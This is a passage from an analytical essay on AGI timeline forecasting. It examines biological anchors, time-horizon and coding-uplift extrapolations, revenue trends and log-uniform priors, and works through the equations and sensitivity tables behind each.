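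An analogy is still useful for finding out what someone assumes. If one person cites the genome project and another cites aeroplanes, they can stop arguing about speed and ask whether current methods lead to AGI at all. But they can't learn from either analogy how far away AGI is, because each describes the distance to a different goal.

An analogy can also suggest a set of comparable cases, as long as forecasters choose them by a rule that ignores the outcome. For example, they might take every major goal that leading researchers in several fields announced in a given decade and record how long each one took. The list should include goals that nobody has reached, because leaving them out would make the typical wait look too short.

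## Can the human brain tell us how much computing is needed?

The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, so some forecasters have used it to calculate the remaining distance instead of arguing from analogies. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated from research on the retina that the brain performs about 10 trillion ($10^{13}$) operations a second. He then extended the trend in computing power and concluded that supercomputers would reach this figure, and AI would match people, around 2010.

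Supercomputers reached that level in 2008, so Moravec was almost exactly right about how fast computing would advance, but he was wrong about how far it had to go. Underestimating the brain would explain only part of his error, because if computing power doubles every year, even a hundredfold underestimate delays the date by less than seven years. A computer fast enough to run a mind is also useless without the right program, and Moravec didn't estimate how much computing it would take to find one, which is a large part of the work.

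### From the brain to a training run

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to estimate how many operations it would take to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020. She then lowered this requirement for later years because she expected algorithms to improve.

She began with the brain's $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses (connections between nerve cells), each of which fires between once every ten seconds and twice a second. Her central estimate for the brain was $10^{15}$ operations a second. She assumed AI would need about ten times as many, because engineers' designs still seemed cruder than the brain's. Judging by existing neural networks, a model performing that many operations would have about $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

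Larger networks need more training examples. Cotra estimated the total computation as

$$C = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

where $F$ is the number of operations per second of the AI's experience, $P$ is the number of parameters, and $K P^{\alpha}$ is the number of examples, with $\alpha$ about 0.8. $H$ is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how long the AI has to act before it finds out whether it did well. Despite the similar name, it describes the training, whereas METR's time horizon describes the trained model.

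$H$ was the biggest source of uncertainty. A model that is learning grammar gets feedback on every word, but one that is learning to master new skills over several months might get it only at the end. Cotra thought any value from one second to several years was plausible, so she made separate estimates for short, medium and long horizons. In the medium case, $H$ is typically about nine hours, or 32,000 seconds. Her median for that case implies about $10^{14}$ examples:

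$$10^{16} \times (3.2 \times 10^4) \times 10^{14} \approx 3 \times 10^{34}$$

She added three other anchors. The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs from birth to about age 32. For the genome anchor, she replaced the parameter count with the 750 million bytes of information in human DNA, because evolution searched through compact genomes rather than all possible brains. For the evolution anchor, she added up the computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons.

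| Anchor | Median operations needed, with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | $10^{31}$ | 20% |
| Genome | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | $10^{38}$ | 15% |
| Evolution | $10^{41}$ | 10% |
| More than any of these | Not estimated | 10% |

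Cotra chose the weights by judgement, but gave reasons for them. She doubted the genome anchor partly because a mouse's genome is about as large as a person's. If genome size determined the cost of training, developers could have spent about $2 million to build a model that learned new video games as well as people do, and nobody had built one. She also ruled out amounts of computing that companies had already used, and gave less probability to amounts they could easily afford, since a company would probably have built transformative AI already if it were that cheap. These changes removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability.

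Finally, Cotra forecast when anyone could afford each amount of computing, given trends in spending, computing prices and algorithms. Epoch AI gives her results as an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. She assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if it required more computing than the evolution anchor. When she released the draft, she called its estimates "very much in flux", and two years later she had moved her own median to 2040.

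### One lifetime and all of evolution

Two of the anchors are simple enough to check by hand. A brain that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second for $10^9$ seconds, or about 32 years, performs

$$10^{15} \times 10^9 = 10^{24}$$

operations. Training GPT-4 took an estimated $2 \times 10^{25}$, or about 20 times as many, and GPT-4 was not transformative.

This is weak evidence against Cotra, who never expected $10^{24}$ to be enough. She set the lifetime anchor's median a thousand times higher, at $10^{27}$, and raised it to $10^{28}$ after ruling out the lowest amounts of computing. Babies may be born with an evolved grasp of faces, language and physics, which AI starts without. AI also learns much less efficiently. GPT-3 trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, trained on 10,000 lifetimes of experience.

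To estimate the computation done over evolution, Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about $10^{21}$ such animals were alive at any time. At $10^4$ operations a second each, they together perform $10^{25}$ a second. Over the roughly $10^{16}$ seconds since neurons first evolved, the total is $10^{41}$ operations.

The two figures are 17 orders of magnitude apart. But if effective compute grew 15-fold a year, it would cross the gap in

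$$\frac{17}{\log_{10} 15} \approx 14 \text{ years}$$

So even a very large uncertainty about the distance becomes a modest uncertainty about the date if growth continues at that pace, but it probably can't. Even if better algorithms supplied half of the 17 orders of magnitude, companies would still need about 300 million times as much physical computing. Limits on chips, electricity and money would slow growth long before that, and reaching the highest anchors could then take many decades.

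### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, argued in 2021 that Cotra was repeating Moravec's mistake. He wrote that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at any given level of knowledge. Ignorance of any one of these is enough to ruin the forecast. Forecasters can extrapolate the growth of computing power, but knowledge is much harder to quantify, and they know almost nothing about how much computing power AGI requires.

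He also thought the brain was a poor guide to the minimum requirement. Most nerve cells fire fewer than 200 times a second, so the brain must do an enormous number of things at once. A chip can perform a billion steps one after another, and some tasks take far fewer operations when done that way. Yudkowsky was therefore confident that someone who understood intelligence well enough could build a mind with less computation than the brain uses. If the current approach was going to take until the 2050s, he expected researchers to find a new one well before then.

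In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, where Cotra wrote her report, agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting a bound. If a crude method would work with $10^{38}$ operations, a cleverer one can only bring the date forward. Cotra gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon approach, or one needing less computing, would work, and Yudkowsky's argument about efficient designs doesn't contradict that.

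This is a good answer to someone who thinks AGI is centuries away. It does little to help anyone choose between 2030 and 2045, because a limit on how late AGI could arrive doesn't rule out earlier dates. The limit is also less secure than it looks, because the evolution anchor counts only the computation in animals' nervous systems. Animals evolved in a real environment, and simulating one rich enough to produce intelligence might take far more computation than simulating the brains in it.

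Yudkowsky's objection also applies to anyone else who gives a date, because any date assumes something about how much computing is needed. He expected AI sooner than Cotra did. Scott Alexander's 2022 essay *Biological Anchors* mentions that Yudkowsky gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. Like Cotra's forecast, those odds depend on a guess about the remaining distance, and he had no measurement to support it either.

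### Alexander's review of the forecast

Alexander returned to the subject in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026), where he argues that most of Cotra's framework has held up remarkably well. AI did improve mainly through more computing, and effective compute was a sensible way to measure the improvement. But he no longer finds her median in the 2050s plausible, and he attributes the error to her estimate of how fast AI would progress.

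His figures come from a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared the forecast with Epoch's data. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the error came from algorithms, which became three times as efficient each year instead of the expected 1.3 times. Physical computing also grew somewhat faster than expected, partly because companies trained their models for longer.

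Cotra's main source on algorithms was a study of image-recognition programs. It found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a leading program from 2012, halved every 16 months, an improvement of nearly 70% a year. Cotra lowered this to about 30% because researchers could work directly on improving scores on narrow tests, but could not yet do the same for transformative AI. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

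According to Alexander, later research showed that the rate depends heavily on the task. By 2019 researchers had already found most of the easy ways to match AlexNet with less computing, while the most advanced models still had a lot of room for improvement. Even if Cotra had kept the original 70%, her estimate would have been well below the actual 200%.

Crox then put Epoch's growth rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, which moved its median from 2043 to 2030. Alexander points out that this matches the current mood, but that is weak support because AGI has not arrived and the mood has shifted several times in the past two years.

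Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, had earlier identified part of the problem, which was that Cotra used wide probability distributions for the distance but treated important growth rates as fixed numbers. This helps explain why she gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as the one many forecasters now consider most likely.

A reader of the review suggested a less flattering explanation. If Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she might have unintentionally adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable. Alexander replied that only one suitable study existed at the time, so she had little room to choose a different number. That is true of algorithms, but she could reasonably change other assumptions. In 2022 she moved her median 12 years closer, partly by lowering her standard for what counts as transformative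 AI. Nobody can tell whether social pressure influenced those other assumptions.

Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than the 2050s, but sees no sign so far of the new approach that Yudkowsky thought would bring it. Critics disagree and point to reasoning models, which improve partly by doing more computation while they answer a question. Cotra's estimates of training don't include this computation. Alexander considers the change too small to explain an error of about 20 years.

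### Speed or distance?

A rough calculation shows how much the error in speed matters. The most advanced AI of 2020 had taken about $10^{23}$ operations to train. If effective compute grows at a constant rate from there, it reaches Cotra's medians in these years:

| Anchor | Growing 3.6-fold a year | Growing 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
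| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

Correcting the growth rate, with the distance unchanged, brings the date for the medium-horizon anchor forward by ten years. At the slower column's constant 3.6-fold a year, effective compute would reach even the evolution anchor by 2052, which was Cotra's median for all the anchors together. She must therefore have assumed that growth slows in later years. That slowdown could still happen, and if it does, the dates in the faster column are too early for the higher anchors.

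The choice among the neural-network anchors matters, although Alexander argues that it hardly does when the whole distance is about 12 orders of magnitude. The short and long horizons give dates 13 years apart at the speed Cotra expected. At the actual speed the dates are seven years apart, which is a large difference when the earlier one is 2028.

He also thinks the short-horizon anchor is ruled out, because AI can already do tasks that take people a few seconds. But he confuses Cotra's horizon with METR's. Her short-horizon hypothesis is that training on brief examples, using about $10^{31}$ operations, is enough to produce transformative AI. At the faster rate, effective compute is now a little above $10^{29}$, so nobody has tested the hypothesis yet.

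If anything, recent progress supports the view that models can learn to do long tasks from brief training examples. Language models do much of their learning by predicting the next word, and the best of them now complete software tasks that take people many hours. That seems to be more than someone who expected training to require long examples would have predicted, which suggests that the remaining distance to advanced capability is shorter. The evidence is not conclusive, because developers now also train models on much longer tasks, and most of the successes are on work that is easy to check.

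Whether the error was in speed or distance also depends partly on how one counts better algorithms. Alexander counts them as growth in effective compute, which makes them part of the speed. In her report, Cotra instead counts them as reducing the amount of computing that transformative AI requires, which makes the mistake about algorithms a mistake about distance. If algorithms improve threefold a year for 11 years, a requirement of $3 \times 10^{34}$ operations falls to about $2 \times 10^{29}$. If they improve 1.3-fold a year, it falls only to about $2 \times 10^{33}$, which is 10,000 times as much.

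The threefold figure is the reduction in computation needed to reach the same performance on things researchers can measure. Cotra had lowered her estimate because she suspected such gains would only partly carry over to transformative AI. She was clearly too pessimistic about language models. But AI still does much worse at messy work. If better algorithms help less with that work, effective compute for transformative AI has grown less than 10.7-fold a year.

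## What score on a progress measure would count as arrival?

Cotra measured the remaining distance in computing power and based her threshold on the brain. By late 2025 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, thought AI systems' test results had become a better guide. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) extends the trend in METR's time horizon until it reaches the length an automated coder would need. The forecaster has to choose that length, because METR's data supply only the trend.

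### From a trend to a date

The group defines an automated coder as AI that, using 5% of a company's computing power, could do as much coding on its own as the company's programmers could do without AI. A forecaster enters the current time horizon, its doubling time, how that doubling time will change, and the horizon an automated coder would need. The program converts the required horizon into an amount of effective compute, then simulates how quickly a leading company will reach that amount, given forecasts of the company's chips, its staff and how much AI will help its researchers. Because thousands of combinations of inputs are plausible, the program draws values from ranges, repeats the simulation many times and reports a spread of dates.

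Later stages cover research taste (skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results) and then AI improving itself. The last stages include AI that matches the best experts at virtually all cognitive work, which is close to what most people mean by AGI. The group calls its conversion from research skill to general skill very rough, so its dates for an automated coder are better grounded than its dates for AGI. It also says that only some of the inputs rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

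### How long a horizon is long enough?

The required horizon is one of the guesses. In December 2025, Kokotajlo asked whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough for an automated coder, or whether it would take 100 years. If the doubling time $d$ is constant, the wait is

$$T = d \log_2 \frac{H^*}{H_0}$$

where $H_0$ is the present horizon and $H^*$ the required one. Suppose that the 80% horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026, that it doubles every four months, and that a work-year is 2,000 hours. A horizon of one work-year is then 9.3 doublings away, or about 37 months, which gives June 2029. Three work-years take about 44 months, until January 2030. Tripling the threshold adds only about six months, because a factor of three is 1.6 doublings. The starting point matters even less. Beginning from the four hours that Naam gives for Mythos Preview would shorten every wait by about six weeks.

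These results depend on the constant doubling time. If each doubling takes $g$ times as long as the one before, the wait for $n$ doublings is

$$T = d\,\frac{g^n - 1}{g - 1}$$

The table compares a constant doubling time with one that grows or shrinks by 10% at each doubling. All three columns start at four months.

| Required 80% horizon | Constant | Each doubling 10% longer | Each doubling 10% shorter |
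|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 23 months | 29 months | 18 months |
| One work-year | 37 months | 57 months | 25 months |
| Three work-years | 44 months | 73 months | 27 months |
| 100 work-years | 64 months | 143 months | 33 months |
| Infinite | Never | Never | 40 months |

If doubling times shrink, the choice of threshold hardly matters. Tripling it from one work-year to three adds six months, and even an infinite horizon arrives in September 2029. If doubling times stay constant at seven months, one work-year is 65 months away and three work-years are 76 months away, a difference of 11 months. If doubling times grow, the same tripling adds 16 months.

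A natural reading of the measure allows an infinite horizon. Kokotajlo suggests that a model has a horizon of, say, a week if a company does better to use the model for much shorter tasks and to hire a person for much longer ones. AI that beats people at coding tasks of any length would then have an infinite horizon, which a steadily doubling horizon would never reach. The group expects such AI eventually, so it prefers a trend that accelerates. For the same reason, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

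An AI company may not need anything so extreme. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues that projects of several years take the same skills as projects of a few months, though a task of a day or a week doesn't require all of them. He expects horizons to stop meaning much once AI can do month-long tasks 80% of the time. He guessed that fully automating research engineering would take about two more years from that point, which replaces some of the guess about hours with a guess about years. Adding those two years to the 23 months in the table gives 47 months, close to the wait for a horizon of three work-years.

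The forecast is far more sensitive to the shape of the trend than to the threshold. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa notes that changing the input for whether doublings get easier could move the automated coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. He doubts that the time horizon is defined well enough for anyone to estimate this input. In December, Kokotajlo found that switching from an accelerating trend to a steady one, with his other inputs unchanged, delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034. A steady trend with a four-month doubling time gave 2030.

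The threshold also has to refer to the same tasks as the trend. Redwood Research puts the horizon on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies at a third to a half of the figure for METR's tasks, a difference of four to six months at the current pace. Naam estimates a much larger gap, with horizons based on test scores 33 times as long as the 80% horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. If the horizon on real work also doubled every four months, a 33-fold gap would add about 20 months. But the rough 80% horizon calculated earlier from OpenAI's success rates was growing at a rate that would double it in about a year and a half. At that rate, starting from Naam's 16 minutes, a horizon of one work-year would be 19 years away.

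That calculation is a poor forecast because it extrapolates a few months of crude data over two decades, but it shows why a threshold chosen for tidy tasks can't simply be applied to messy ones. A company might also be able to do without its engineers while AI's horizon on messy work is still much shorter than a year, since managers can divide large projects into smaller ones.

### Kokotajlo's shorter threshold

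In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the change to how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 was. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

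The new threshold probably caused less of this change than the new doubling time did. In the constant column above, cutting the threshold from three years to one brings arrival forward by only six months, and by less if the trend is accelerating. Lifland's median moved at least as far, even though the update doesn't list a similar cut among his changes.

It is reasonable to lower a threshold after seeing a model do more useful work than its horizon would suggest. But Opus 4.6 had also raised the trend line, so lowering the threshold because of it risks counting the same evidence twice. The change also rested on an impression of how capable the model was. Someone less impressed by it could have kept the three-year threshold, and METR's measurements would not have shown which threshold was right.

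### Why the group now prefers coding uplift

In December, Kokotajlo was already uneasy about relying on the time horizon. He wrote that he would rather extrapolate coding uplift (how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it) if there were good data. By August the group had made uplift its favourite method, mainly because it found the threshold much easier to judge. An engineer can at least imagine what working 20 times as fast would involve.

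The group assumes that the extra speed, uplift minus one, grows exponentially. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so subtracting one leaves only AI's contribution. If $U_0$ is today's uplift, $U^*$ the uplift at which an automated coder exists, and $d$ the doubling time of the extra speed, the wait is

$$T = d \log_2 \frac{U^* - 1}{U_0 - 1}$$

Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. The extra speed, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so counting from August 2026, uplift would reach the threshold in May 2028.

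In the full AI Futures Model, the median uplift when the automated coder arrives is 32. Kokotajlo chose 20 because the full model doesn't allow for AI completing coding tasks less efficiently than people. Using 32 would delay the forecast arrival by less than four months, and using 10 would bring it forward by about five. The choice of threshold therefore matters less here than it does for the time horizon. There, Kokotajlo is unsure whether the threshold is one month or 100 years, and going from one to the other would take more than three years of steady progress.

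Nobody knows today's uplift well, so the next table varies it and holds the five-month doubling time and the threshold of 20 fixed.

| Present uplift | Source of the estimate | Wait for an uplift of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's study | 44 months |
| 1.2 | High end of METR's study | 33 months |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median in August | 21 months |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 13 months |
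| 12 | Anthropic staff polls, October 2026 | 4 months |

METR's study probably underestimates the speedup from AI, as METR itself thinks, because programmers who expected AI to help them a lot were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate it, since an earlier METR study found that people consistently overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 falls between the two. He also took account of a private estimate by Greenblatt that AI made all research labour, not just coding, 1.7 times as productive.

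The October polls are especially hard to take literally. METR gave them little weight because staff had put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals don't make a whole company equally fast, as Infobae explains. The reported coding uplift of 12 was double what staff had reported a few months earlier, when they were using Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. If the true uplift were 12, this method would put an automated coder only months away. Yet METR found that AI was still mainly assisting Anthropic's researchers. Either staff overestimated their gains, or AI can make people 12 times as productive and still be further from replacing them than the method implies.

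The growth rate comes from similar surveys. In September 2025, Anthropic staff reported a median uplift of 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and seven months later the geometric mean was 4 with Mythos Preview. The extra speed had grown twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. But this compares a median with a geometric mean, and the earlier survey covered only 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool. Lifland and colleagues also noted that Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and corrected the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

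Kokotajlo argues that exaggeration by staff doesn't matter for the growth rate unless it has been getting worse. This is true if they always report, say, twice the real extra speed. The real extra speed would then have risen from 0.125 to 1.5, which is still twelvefold. But if they overstate their total speed by 20% each time, the true uplift rose from 1.04 to 3.33, and the extra speed grew 56-fold. When uplift is close to 1, a small error in the reports greatly changes the calculated growth rate. The safest course would be to measure uplift several times in controlled trials, as Kokotajlo had wished for in December.

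Uplift also involves an assumption about the hardest work. If AI does a fraction $f$ of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the uplift is

$$U = \frac{1}{1 - f}$$

An uplift of 2 then means AI has automated half the work, and an uplift of 20 means it has automated 95%. Complete automation would require infinite uplift, much like the infinite horizon. The group avoids this by requiring an automated coder only to equal human programmers overall, so it can be slow at some tasks. Its model also assumes that the share of coding AI can do follows an S-shaped curve with a default ceiling of 105%, so AI passes 100% at a finite level of ability. With a ceiling of exactly 100%, there would always be some coding that people did better. Kwa calls the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary.

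### Revenue, and a list of gaps

Companies report their revenue, so forecasters don't have to rely on staff to estimate it. In December the AI Futures Project did a simple extrapolation from the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. It would reach $10 trillion in spring 2030. The group acknowledged that it was unclear how much revenue would count as AGI, and that growth in every earlier fast-growing technology industry had eventually levelled off.

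The August version links revenue to ability by noting that the leading company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. As a threshold, the forecasters guess the company's annual revenue when it first has an automated coder. They expect revenue growth to slow to between five- and sevenfold a year, so a tenfold error in the threshold would shift the date by 14 to 17 months. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. A company could therefore pass the threshold by selling more of an assistant that still needs an engineer's help, or fall short of it by keeping an automated coder for its own research.

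An earlier method, benchmarks and gaps, set no single threshold. Forecasters first estimated when AI would saturate RE-Bench, a set of machine learning engineering tasks from METR. They then listed what AI would still lack at that point and estimated how long each gap would take to close. The gaps included handling longer projects, slower feedback and large existing codebases, and becoming cheaper and faster than people. The forecasters also added time for gaps nobody had thought of. This method gave the group a median date of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger target than an automated coder.

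Listing the gaps makes it easier for critics to say which part of a forecast they reject. But developers can improve quickly at whatever they can measure, and the gaps are on the list mainly because nobody could measure them well. Forecasts that use the speed of benchmark progress are therefore likely to overestimate how fast the gaps will close. The total time also depends on whether the gaps close together or in sequence. If four gaps take six months each, closing them all could take anything from six months to two years. Newman's hidden work falls under the allowance for unknown gaps, the item with the least evidence.

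### How much of the way has AI come?

Some researchers have tried to estimate directly what share of the distance AI has already covered. The economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their own subfields had moved towards human-level ability over the previous 20 years, and they typically answered 5–10% of the way. At that rate, covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, so Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably centuries away.

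His question has an advantage, because experts know more about the past of their own subfield than about the future of AI as a whole. But to answer it they still have to imagine the complete set of abilities, including those needed for problems nobody has met yet, and that set is what is in dispute. The calculation also assumes that every subfield advances at a constant speed, but neural networks have since brought rapid gains to many subfields at once, including speech recognition and translation.

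*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Dawn Song and colleagues, replaces the experts' impressions with tests. It defines AGI as AI with the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The tests cover ten broad abilities, such as mathematics, reasoning and visual processing, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero for storing long-term memories.

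GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points higher. At the same pace, AI would gain the remaining 43 points by early 2029. But the score depends on how the abilities are weighted. If long-term memory storage counted for half of the total instead of a tenth, and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score about 32%, even though neither its abilities nor the distance to AGI would have changed.

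Even if the weights were perfect, gaining the same number of points could take different amounts of time. The remaining points might take decades or arrive all at once, as the medals might for Newman's robot athlete.

Kwa's model shows how large this effect can be. He measures progress by the share of AI research that AI can automate, rather than by a time horizon, and this share rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. On his curve, the steps from 50% to 73%, 73% to 88%, 88% to 95%, and 95% to 98% each take the same multiplication of effective compute, so the final gain of 3 percentage points requires as much progress as the first gain of 23.

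Kwa thinks each of those steps requires between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute, so going from 50% to 99% automation takes between three and more than eight orders of magnitude. He assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, which together make 13-fold growth. If that continued, people who agreed that AI could already do half the work could still expect waits ranging from less than three years to seven and a half. His simulations, which also let automation speed up research and the growth of computing slow down, give a median date in 2032 for 99% automation.

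The 99% threshold is another choice. On the same curve, 99.9% is about 1.5 times as far from the halfway point as 99% is. Such choices are easier to see in Kwa's version because it has only eight inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa describes his inputs as educated guesses.

### When three methods agree

In August the AI Futures Project found that forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates for an automated coder. Kokotajlo wrote that he had not worked out the answers beforehand, and that the agreement gave him some reason for more confidence. The group considered that it might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed its existing views. Its members tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift method before he set his uplift inputs.

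The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if three teams had worked separately, because Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all three methods himself and had been thinking about AI timelines for years. Someone who feels that an automated coder is about two years away can unintentionally choose inputs that produce that date with any of these methods. All three methods also use the same forecasts of chips, staff and research progress, so an error in those forecasts would move all the dates in the same direction.

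If three estimates each have a typical error of $\sigma$, and the correlation between any two errors is $\rho$, the typical error of their average is

$$\sigma \sqrt{\frac{1 + 2\rho}{3}}$$

Averaging in two more methods would reduce the error by 42% if the three methods' errors were independent, but by only 7% if the errors had a correlation of 0.8.

A better test is to have different people use the same method. The group's three forecasters share a model and discuss the same evidence, yet in August their median dates for the arrival of an automated coder were more than two years apart.

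| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasters adjusted these dates by hand. Halstead thought a 70% chance by January 2030 was too confident and reduced it to 60%. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for a shortage of training data and unnoticed mistakes in the model.

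Such mistakes had already made a large difference. The version behind *AI 2027* dated a superhuman coder to January 2027 using the group's central inputs, and the December 2025 version dated it to December 2031. New estimates of the inputs, including slower growth in a leading company's computing power and staff, accounted for about two of those five years. The rest came from the group's decisions about how research, computing and automation interact, and from a bug in the older version. The group said these improvements had changed its views more than new evidence about AI had.

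The group was surprised again in November, this time by a larger acceleration than it had expected. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated from METR's report on Anthropic that using AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. A superhuman AI researcher is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

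They again used several methods. Extending the recent improvement in research taste gave July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that AI had automated gave late 2027. Self-reported uplift gave mid-2028. They also kept only the simulated futures in the AI Futures Model that matched the new estimate of acceleration, and their median date was February 2027.

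The February date is the least secure. It came from a small and unusual minority of simulations, and if the model was wrong in a way its inputs can't represent, selecting those runs won't correct it. The date moved later when the group also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May. Most of the other methods rely on Anthropic's figures, so their agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi accepts that forecasts should move earlier after METR's report, but gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a somewhat less than 50% chance.

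The main objection to all these models is that a precise date can hide forecasters' initial disagreement. Someone who enters a required horizon of one month and someone who enters 100 years will both get a smooth curve and a median date given to the month, although neither can show that their threshold is right. The models do allow forecasters to identify this disagreement and calculate how much it changes the date.

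Forecasting models that let users enter their own horizon are less useful to people who, like Narayanan and Kapoor, doubt that any score on a software test would show that AI could replace engineers. These people can't express that doubt by entering a longer horizon. They would have to set aside some probability that the measure itself is wrong, and they can't use the measure to work out how much.

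## What probabilities fit a distance nobody knows?

People who doubt that any test score measures the distance to AGI can still assign probabilities to that distance. One way is to ignore how AGI might be built and base the probabilities only on how much effort has gone into AI so far and the fact that this effort hasn't yet produced AGI.

### Equal chances for each doubling of effort

In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt considered one-off problems for which nobody knows the required effort even to an order of magnitude. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture and producing a machine superintelligence. His rough test for such a problem is that no tenfold range seems more than 30% likely to contain its true difficulty. By contrast, giving every child a laptop is hard, but planners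 could estimate its cost fairly well.

He assumes that a problem has a fixed difficulty $D$, and that people solve it as soon as their total effort reaches $D$. He proposes a log-uniform prior for $D$. A prior is the set of probabilities a forecaster holds before considering the evidence in question, and a log-uniform one gives each order of magnitude the same probability. It needs a lower limit $x$ and an upper limit $M$, because the probabilities must sum to 1. To pass the 30% test, $M$ must be at least 2,000 times $x$. On a logarithmic scale, a realistic prior would look more like a smooth hump than a flat line between two limits, but in his example the flat prior is rarely wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range.

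Before work starts, the chance that $D$ is less than some amount $z$ is

$$P(D \le z) = \frac{\ln(z/x)}{\ln(M/x)}$$

Suppose that people have now spent $E$ without success, so $D$ must be larger than $E$. The chance that they succeed by the time they have spent $k$ times as much is

$$P(D \le kE \mid D > E) = \frac{\ln(kE/x) - \ln(E/x)}{\ln(M/x) - \ln(E/x)} = \frac{\ln k}{\ln(M/E)}$$

The lower limit has dropped out, so the forecaster only has to choose $M$. If $M$ is 1,000 times the effort so far, about ten doublings remain before effort reaches $M$, and the next one has a 10% chance of success. If it fails, the probability is spread over the remaining nine or so, and the following doubling has an 11% chance. If $M$ is a million times the effort so far, about 20 doublings remain, and the next one has a 5% chance.

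The chance of success in a given year depends on how quickly those doublings come. If total effort grows by a factor of $G$ that year, the chance is $\ln G / \ln(M/E)$. The last row of the table uses the growth in effective compute that Crox found when he checked Cotra's forecast.

| Growth in total effort | $M/E$ = 1,000 | $M/E$ = 1 million | $M/E$ = 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% a year (the same effort every year for 70 years) | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
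| 11% a year | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Doubling every year | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 10.7-fold a year | 34% | 17% | 9% |

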